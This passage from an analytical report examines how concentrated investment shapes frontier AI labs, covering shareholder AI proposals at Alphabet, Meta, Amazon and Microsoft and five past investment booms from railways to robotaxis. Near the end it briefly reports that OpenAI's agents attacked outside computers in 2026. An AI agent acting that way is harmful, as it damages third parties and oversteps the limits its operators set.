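The campaign did not turn Exxon away from oil. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) describes Exxon's $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled the company's production in the largest American oil field. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned low-carbon spending from $30 billion to $20 billion, citing weak demand and less government support (Semafor, *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third*, 2025). It also plans to raise its oil and gas output to the equivalent of 5.5 million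 barrels a day by 2030 (Majid, *ExxonMobil to slash low-carbon spending by US$10bn*).

The reduced $20 billion is still far more than Exxon promised in 2021, but it covers a longer period, and government subsidies may explain much of the increase. The new directors could change plans only in ways that they and the rest of the board expected to be profitable. A lab that adopted a safety policy under similar pressure could drop it as soon as it became expensive. The same campaign would not have elected any directors at Alphabet or Meta, because the founders have enough votes to choose the board.

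### AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

Shareholders have filed a growing number of proposals about AI at the big technology companies, and all of those covered here have failed. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, counts at least ten in 2026 across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the most so far. Average support fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026.

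Those averages exaggerate the recent loss of interest, because support for proposals that were resubmitted in 2026 hardly changed. The average fell partly because shareholders also voted on new, less popular proposals.

The official results also make outside support look much smaller than it is. If insiders hold 60 percent of the votes and oppose a proposal that gets 15 percent of the total, the proposal won 37.5 percent of the outside vote (15 of 40 points). At Alphabet, special shares with ten votes each carry 58.9 percent of the voting power, and the founders own most of them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, estimates the outside vote by assuming that the holders of these shares always voted with the board. Those shares made up about 68 percent of the votes counted, because many outside shareholders didn't vote.

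| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 8.2% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
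| Alphabet | Report on AI and water use | – | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Report on the data used to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | at least 26.0% |
| Meta | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | – | 6.9% | at least 17.6% |
| Amazon | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% | – |
| Microsoft | Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | over 26% | vote due December 8 | – |

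The Meta figures that exclude insiders' votes are minimums based on the founder's 60.8 percent of the voting power. The actual figures would be higher if some outside shareholders didn't vote.

The climate request's share of the official vote was two and a half times as large at Amazon as at Alphabet, but its share was larger at Alphabet when insiders' votes are excluded. The founders' control matters most on proposals to reduce it. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote got 31.1 percent of the official vote and about 96 percent of the vote among outside shareholders.

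Nearly all these proposals asked for a report. At Alphabet's 2025 meeting, for example, a proposal for a report on AI-driven advertising and human rights got about 14 percent of the vote, and one on discrimination by generative AI got less than half a percent, according to TechGraph. None of the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot concerned catastrophic accidents, testing before release or the speed of development, so Google DeepMind could have trained its next model on the same schedule even if all ten had passed.

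The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the training-data proposals, while religious and ethical funds filed most of the others at Alphabet. Groups with different politics are therefore worried about AI, which could help a safety proposal. The other three conservative proposals at Alphabet each got less than 5 percent of outside shareholders' votes.

### Whether the votes changed anything

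A proposal can influence a company without passing. In October 2025 Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee, which it later cited when opposing the proposal on AI oversight. According to the data company's analysis, this is the only case on the 2026 ballot in which a proposal may have influenced Alphabet. The committee met once in 2025, and Alphabet may have created it for other reasons.

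Microsoft's case shows that shareholders' influence is hard to separate from other pressure. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) recounts that the company's first review found no misuse of its technology by the Israeli military. After press reports, a second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud. The shareholder proposal for a wider report won over 26 percent of the vote in 2025, and in June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of the second review, which the investors consider inadequate. Journalists seem to have prompted the second review, and employees had raised the same risks since 2024, though shareholders may have helped keep attention on the issue.

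Shareholder proposals have had clearer effects on pollution. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of individual factories, which found that companies reduced toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals. Regulators and researchers can measure what a factory releases, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI lab's work is.

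### A weaker right to file proposals

Shareholder proposals on social questions were more successful five years ago. Broccardo and colleagues report that 20 percent of environmental and social proposals won a majority in the first half of 2021, up from 3 percent in 2016. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026.

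Fewer proposals now reach a vote. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that shareholders had filed 275 environmental and social proposals by the end of June 2026, compared with 482 a year earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had also mostly stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and SEC staff agreed on only five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

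In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that makes companies put shareholders' proposals on the ballot. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules. According to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026), Microsoft has agreed to keep the existing rights through 2027. If other companies don't do the same, the shareholders of a careless company might be the first to lose these rights, since its managers would gain the most from removing them.

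Anthropic's new shareholders may never get to use the federal rule. It requires them to hold their shares for at least a year before filing, so those who bought in the IPO would have to wait until November 2027, and even then they could not outvote the founders.

### What investors have published about AI

Some large investors have set out what they expect from companies that use AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, said in 2023 that boards should take responsibility for AI, companies should be open about how they use it, and managers should assess its risks. Later that year, dozens of venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to encourage the companies they fund to anticipate risks and test their products.

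These documents are too general for anyone to tell whether they changed a lab's conduct. A lab with an active board and a published safety policy could claim to meet all of them while racing as fast as its rivals. The venture firms didn't promise to withhold money from a company that ignored the commitments. An investor that wanted evidence of its influence could publish a specific request, such as four weeks of outside testing before each release, and report which labs agreed.

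### From disclosure to conditions

Most AI proposals ask for information, and a critic could object that information doesn't slow the race between labs. A company can publish a report at little cost, and shareholders may feel they have achieved something while the race continues. Proposals with more specific demands tend to get less support. Glass Lewis concludes that investors prefer to let boards decide how to oversee AI. A proposal to change one committee's duties got only 3.7 percent of votes, so a proposal to limit training would probably get very few.

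On the other hand, disclosure lets investors and lenders check whether a lab meets safety conditions they set later. If a lab publishes how many days it tested each model, a later investor can require at least 30 days and see whether the lab complied. If it publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety, a lender could charge more interest when the share falls below 10 percent. Without these figures, the lab can agree to either condition and break it undetected.

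This works only if the disclosure contains the right figures. Alphabet's board opposed most of the ten proposals in 2026 by arguing that existing policies or reports already covered the subject. A successful request for "a report on AI risk" might produce another such document. A proposal for three or four numbers, defined in advance and checked by an outsider, would be harder to satisfy with general statements.

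Shareholder votes may not be the main way to get such numbers. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure for safety computing before it had any public shareholders, and the outside evaluators it has promised could produce more figures. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can vote down any shareholder proposal. Public shareholders have a better chance at Amazon and Microsoft, which supply computing power to the leading labs and where no founder controls the vote. They could propose that each company publish any safety terms in its contracts with those labs.

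## What earlier investment booms did to speed, variety and safety

The largest AI funding rounds are less than two years old, too recent to show how they affected the race, research or safety. Earlier booms in technology investment have had longer to show their effects, and five of them bear on the three claims about concentrated financing: British railways in the 1840s, computer disk drives around 1980, telecoms in the late 1990s, clean energy from about 2006 and self-driving cars since 2015.

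In each case, private investors paid for a lot of building before anyone knew what the technology would earn, but the kind of investor varied. Individual savers funded the railways, venture funds backed disk drives and much of clean energy, and equipment makers financed a good part of the telecoms boom. Self-driving cars depended on a few rich companies, as frontier AI does. If the same problem appears regardless of who supplied the money, concentrated funding probably didn't cause it.

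None of the five booms closely matches AI. The first four spread money across dozens or hundreds of companies, while a handful of labs receives most of the money for frontier models. AI systems also already do a growing share of the labs' research, whereas trains played no part in designing later railways. The accidents differ too, because a train or car crash hurts people nearby and everyone else can learn from it.

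### Railways and the belief in direct lines

British railway investment peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The peak equaled 7 percent of British GDP and half of all investment in the country, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. The four American technology companies with the biggest spending plans for 2026 may spend up to $740 billion, a little over 2 percent of American GDP and about a third of the railway peak's share of British GDP.

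The money clearly sped up building. Every railway line needed permission from Parliament, which authorised 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Promoters rushed to submit their plans before a yearly deadline, and established companies proposed some lines mainly to keep rivals out. Enthusiasm then collapsed, and in 1850 Parliament authorised only eight miles. But Odlyzko notes that companies still spent more in 1850 than in any year before 1845, because they had put so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. Anthropic's contracts for computing power could similarly keep data centre construction going for years after investors lose interest.

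Much of the building was wasteful. The historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network of 13,000 miles that he argues would have served Britain as well as the 20,000 miles it had by 1914, for about a quarter less money. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts this estimate and traces much of the waste to the mistaken belief, held by nearly everyone in the 1840s, that railways would earn most of their money by linking big cities. Companies therefore built straight "direct lines" that missed the towns in between, but short local journeys turned out to matter more.

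Concentrated funding can't explain this mistake, because practically all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Thousands of them shared the same wrong idea. Casson thinks stronger government planning in 1845 would have prevented most of the waste. Odlyzko replies that the planners believed in direct lines too (the prime minister, Robert Peel, was an ardent supporter) and would probably have built more of them. On this evidence, having many funders doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas, though a single funder with the wrong idea could do even more damage.

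The railway boom paid for some unusual engineering. On the South Devon line, Isambard Kingdom Brunel used pumping stations to suck air out of a pipe between the rails, so that air pressure pushed the trains along. The company abandoned the system after about a year. Brunel's extra-wide track lasted longer, but in 1846 Parliament made a narrower width the standard for most new passenger lines. Parliament therefore did more than investors to narrow the range of designs, and it had a good reason, since trains couldn't run from one width of track onto the other.

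Powerful critics, including The Times and The Economist, attacked the boom while it was happening. Odlyzko thinks they misunderstood the danger, and that their warnings may even have led people to invest more. Warnings about AI could have a similar effect, because investors can take a claim that a technology is dangerously powerful as a sign of its power.

### Brakes and signals before Armagh

By the early 1870s engineers knew how to prevent many railway accidents. The block system divides a line into sections and lets only one train into each at a time. Interlocking connects the signals to the movable rails at junctions, so a signalman can't signal a train onto a route that isn't set for it. Continuous brakes act on every carriage, whereas older trains had brakes only on the engine and a few vans.

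Government inspectors had recommended safety equipment for years but couldn't compel railway companies to install it. The inspectors attributed 60 accidents in 1870 to a lack of interlocking, 43 to the lack of a block system and 10 to weak brakes, according to a parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard under *Railway Accidents*. Collisions killed 51 people that year. Another 90 railway workers died in accidents officially attributed mostly to their own carelessness.

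Variety made the problem worse, because each company fitted the brake its managers preferred, and different types often couldn't work together when carriages from two companies ran in the same train. Catskill Archive's *The Perfect Train-Brake* recounts that in 1877 the Board of Trade, the department responsible for railways, complained that the companies had not even tried to agree on what a good continuous brake should do. About two years later, according to Hansard, an MP called Baxter asked Parliament to require suitable brakes within a fixed time, but the companies stayed free to choose for another decade.

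In June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided it and took the front part ahead. The rear part had too little braking power to hold, so it rolled back down the hill and hit the next train. The crash killed 80 people and injured 260, about a third of them children, according to the Petersfield Post's *How an 1873 rail disaster near Guildford helped launch the modern era*. The train had a type of continuous brake that stopped working once the crew uncoupled the carriages. An automatic brake would have come on by itself. A month later, Hansard records, an MP asked whether the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles.

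Parliament passed a law within three months of the collision at Armagh. The act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board of Trade order any railway to install the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes by a deadline. Most main lines in England already had the block system by then. Voluntary adoption had worked on the busiest lines, where collisions were most likely, but failed on quieter ones like the line at Armagh.

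Missing equipment therefore put passengers and workers at risk for more than ten years after it became available. The boom may have contributed by leaving many companies with poor returns and little money to spare. But the law came more than 40 years after the boom's peak, so there could be many other causes. The railways offer a clearer lesson about voluntary promises like those in the White House accord of 2026, because some companies waited until the law forced them to act, even though they had good advice from inspectors and every chance to follow it.

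### Disk drives and plans that could not all succeed

Between 1977 and 1984, American venture firms put almost $400 million into 43 makers of Winchester disk drives, which seal the disks and the heads that read them in one case. In mid-1983, 12 of these companies had a combined market value of over $5 billion. By the end of 1984, it had fallen to about $1.4 billion.

Each investment seemed sensible on its own, but together they were what Stevenson and Sahlman's *Capital Market Myopia* calls "a prescription for disaster". If each of the 43 companies had planned to win a tenth of the market, any one plan could have worked, but together they would have needed 430 percent of it. An investor could make this mistake without copying anyone, just by studying one company at a time. Stevenson and Sahlman argue that investors should have seen the problem coming.

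Frontier labs could be in a milder version of the same position. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic needs roughly $200 billion in yearly revenue by about 2028 to meet its commitments, and its rivals have large commitments too. Whether all the plans can succeed depends on how much the whole market grows, which no one can judge from a single lab's accounts.

Disk drive makers competed mostly on size and price. Their drives shrank from 14 inches to 8, then 5¼ and 3½, but nearly all kept the same basic design. New companies were more likely to survive if they used proven parts to open up a new market than if they relied on new parts. Similarly, an AI start-up can usually sell a new product built on a transformer more easily than a replacement for the transformer. Money could also keep a weak competitor going for years. Century Data, for example, lost most of its market share before its owner,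 Xerox, closed it in 1988, according to a note in *Rigid Disk Drive Industry*.

Stevenson and Sahlman worried that the excess would also damage American industry. Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000) returned to the question 15 years later in *Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength*. By then American companies such as Seagate and Quantum were among the world's leading drive makers. Investors lost heavily, but computer buyers got cheaper storage and the industry survived. The case offers almost no evidence about safety, since a broken disk drive could lose a customer's files but hardly ever injured anyone.

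### Telecoms makers that lent to their customers

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. Many of them bought their equipment with loans from the manufacturers, an arrangement called vendor financing. In *Vendor finance*, Peterson counts equipment makers among the "biggest and most reckless lenders" of the boom.

A simple example shows why this lending could look sensible. Suppose a manufacturer spends $60 million making equipment, sells it for $100 million and lends the buyer the full price. If the buyer repays, the manufacturer makes $40 million. If the buyer goes bankrupt and the manufacturer recovers 14 cents on the dollar, it loses $46 million. The manufacturer makes money overall as long as fewer than about 47 percent of its borrowers fail, so it can lend to much riskier customers than a bank can. A bank that lends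 the same $100 million earns only interest if the buyer repays, and loses $86 million if the buyer goes bankrupt.

Lending to customers is risky for a manufacturer because borrowers in one industry tend to fail together. In 2000 Lucent, the largest American telecom equipment manufacturer, committed $5.7 billion in credit to its customers, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Its Canadian rival Nortel lent $150 million to NETtel, which went bankrupt that October, and the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million. IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model* describes other Nortel customers in trouble, including one that defaulted on an $8.1 million interest payment.

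According to Treasury & Risk (2001), finance professor Cecilia Ricci warned as early as the summer of 2000 that manufacturers were giving customers with doubtful credit up to nine years to repay. Much of the equipment would be out of date before then.

The loans could also give a supplier power over its customer. Tech Monitor names Lucent as the most aggressive lender and reports that it repeatedly gave Winstar, which connected office buildings by radio, more time to pay. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. An American court later found that Lucent had used its position as lender to make Winstar buy equipment it didn't yet need, so that Lucent could report higher sales. This is the clearest historical case of a supplier using its money to speed up a customer. Nobody has shown that Amazon, Google or Nvidia has done this to a lab. Their investments are also mostly in shares, which a lab can't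 default on.

Questionable accounting and vendor financing brought Lucent close to collapse, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. Nortel had cut the credit it offered customers from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion by March 2001, but it went bankrupt in 2009 after an accounting scandal and other problems.

The telecom networks outlasted many of the companies that built them. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre alone cost roughly $100 billion, and several companies laid cables along similar routes. Competition pushed prices down "to previously unheard of levels", according to the American bank regulator FDIC. That hurt the builders but later helped internet companies that needed cheap capacity. Data centres might survive a bust in the same way, though AI chips go out of date much faster than buried cable. A crash could therefore ruin several labs and still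 leave cheap computing power for whichever labs competed next.

Euromoney's *How the big ones got away* reports that large bankrupt operators were soon looking for new money, and that small companies that had carefully avoided bankruptcy might lose out to them. If lab leaders expect the same treatment, they have less reason to be careful.

### Clean energy after the money left

Venture investors moved into clean energy suddenly. In 2006 they put $123 million into the first funding rounds of 16 new companies, and in 2008 they put nearly $1 billion into those of more than 100, according to a researcher's post for the Clean Energy Trust. From 2009 to 2016 they funded barely 25 new companies a year.

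Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* that venture capitalists spent over $25 billion on cleantech from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half. More than 90 percent of the clean energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return even the money investors had put in, according to E&E News' *Venture capital ‘broken’ for clean energy*. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 was almost five times as large as all the venture investment in cleantech from 2006 to 2011, without adjusting for inflation.

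The heaviest losses came from companies developing new materials, chemical processes and other hardware. Solyndra and Nanosolar, for example, made solar panels from thin films of other materials instead of the usual silicon wafers. Their designs might have become cheaper with years of manufacturing experience, but makers of silicon panels already had that experience and could borrow methods from the chip industry. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 despite a government-guaranteed loan of $535 million. Silicon panels kept getting cheaper and now dominate the market.

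The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech* reports that clean energy start-ups were worse investments than medical and software start-ups that raised their first money in the same years. A software company can often find out within a few years whether customers want its product. A new solar material may need a factory and ten years, which is as long as a venture fund usually lasts. In 2016 Bill Gates and other rich investors started a clean energy fund of more than $1 billion with a planned life of 20 years, partly to solve this problem.

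In this case plentiful funding widened the range of technologies, and the loss of that funding narrowed it. Unusual AI labs such as Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs may be in a similar position today. Investors can afford to back them while money is plentiful, but in a crash the labs with large sales would probably keep their funding longer. The end of the boom may therefore threaten variety in AI research more than the boom itself does.

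### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison on safety, because companies with rich backers raced to develop a form of AI that could kill people outside the company. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and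 operators had encountered people doing so. When the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's design delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to respond to the emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as the reason that nothing else prevented the crash. Several of the missing safeguards would have cost little:

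| Safeguard | What Uber did before the crash | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A second person in the car | Removed in autumn 2017, which let Uber run more test cars | Restored |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched off during self-driving, because its radar might interfere with Uber's | Kept on, after Uber changed its radar frequency |
| Checks of video from inside the car | Rare, mostly after someone reported a problem | Monitoring of operators' attention as they drove |
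| Braking to soften an unavoidable crash | Ruled out by design | Allowed |

Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own braking system working, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager responsible only for the risks of road testing, so a lack of money doesn't explain these gaps. Removing the second operator fits the idea that a race leads companies to cut safety, since Uber said the change let it put more cars on the road. But the NTSB didn't investigate pressure from investors, and Uber also argued that a new tablet had made the job simple enough for one person.

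Uber stopped road tests for nine months. When it started again, it drove at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Other companies also became less optimistic about how soon they could launch. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. At the end of 2020, Uber handed its self-driving business to Aurora, a smaller company in which it also invested $400 million.

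### Why Cruise closed and Waymo survived

Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had plenty of money but also strong reasons to hurry. In 2018 a SoftBank fund promised it $2.25 billion, but $1.35 billion of that was due only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. In 2021 Cruise told investors that its yearly revenue could reach $50 billion by 2030.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it concluded Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024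 GM, Cruise's majority owner, stopped paying for robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and said the business would need too much more time and money.

Waymo moved more slowly, selling its first robotaxi rides nearly ten years after Google started the project in 2009. Alphabet covered the losses for most of that time, and Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95 percent lower by its count, at about three instead of 58.

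*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Waymo compiled these figures itself and that some safety advocates consider its data incomplete. Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

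An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Carscoops and Waymo may be counting different kinds of crash.

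Growth can raise the total number of accidents even when the accident rate falls. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Similarly, an AI model could be safer per task but cause more accidents in total if it performs a hundred times as many tasks.

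Even Waymo's record is too short to measure the rarest harms. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about three over the distance Waymo has driven. A count that small can't reliably show whether a car kills half as often as human drivers do or just as often. A lab would find it far harder to show that its model had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

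Waymo's survival fits the hopeful claim that patient investors give companies room to work on safety, but Cruise had a rich parent too, so money alone can't explain their different outcomes. Deadlines and revenue targets are plausible causes, as they were in the workplace injury studies, and so is the way each company dealt with regulators. Waymo may also have had better engineers or better luck.

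A few rich backers were also enough to sustain at least three approaches to self-driving cars. Waymo combines cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and funds its work from car sales. The British company Wayve, which trains a single neural network to do most of the driving, raised about $1 billion in 2024 from SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft.

### The five booms compared

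| Boom | Main source of money | Speed | Variety | Who bore the cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Individual savers | Very fast building, then years of finishing unprofitable lines | Many companies with one mistaken idea | Passengers and workers, until the law of 1889 made companies pay |
| Disk drives, 1977–84 | Venture funds, then the stock market | Fast, with many failures | New sizes, same basic design | Little physical danger |
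| Telecoms, 1996–2001 | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers | Faster than demand grew | Several kinds of network, with duplicated cables | Little physical danger |
| Clean energy, 2006–11 | Venture funds, with some government loans | Many start-ups, but too little time for slow technologies | Wider in the boom, narrower after it | Little evidence |
| Self-driving cars, since 2015 | Technology companies, car makers and a few large funds | Early road tests, then a slowdown after accidents | Several approaches survive | People on the road at Uber and Cruise, the owner at Waymo |

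The results for speed, in the first column, are the most consistent. Money sped up building in all five cases, whether it came from thousands of savers or a few corporations. That supports the view that the amount of money matters more for speed than the number of funders. The results for variety are mixed, and they don't appear to depend on the number of funders either.

Only two of the five booms in the table, railways and self-driving cars, involved serious physical danger, so the evidence on safety is much thinner than the table suggests. If half of all dangerous new industries neglect safety in their early years, with or without a boom, then two out of two would do so a quarter of the time by chance. There is also no comparison group of similar technologies that grew without a rush of money, and some of those may have been developed just as carelessly.

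People remember booms that ended badly, and this affects which cases get chosen. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, that was just as speculative but made money for its investors. It looked like a failure after prices collapsed in 1837 and like a success a few years later, once the lines were running. Verdicts on self-driving cars have changed just as quickly. At the end of 2022, shortly after Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, patient funding would have looked like a waste of money. A verdict reached in 2026 on AI funding could be equally premature.

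A better test would compare companies within one boom. American regulators have collected reports of self-driving crashes since 2021, so researchers could check whether a company's crash rate rises before a launch deadline or falls after a large funding round. They can't do this for AI labs, which have no similar duty to report every accident in a standard form.

The most important difference between the earlier booms and AI is how much time there is to learn from accidents. British inspectors could study decades of small accidents before the Armagh rail disaster, and Uber could fix its cars after one death. Labs can learn from some AI accidents too, as when OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after its agents attacked outside computers. But Britain took 12 years to go from the Board of Trade's complaint about train brakes to a law requiring them, while the whole takeoff in Gan's race model lasts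 18 months.
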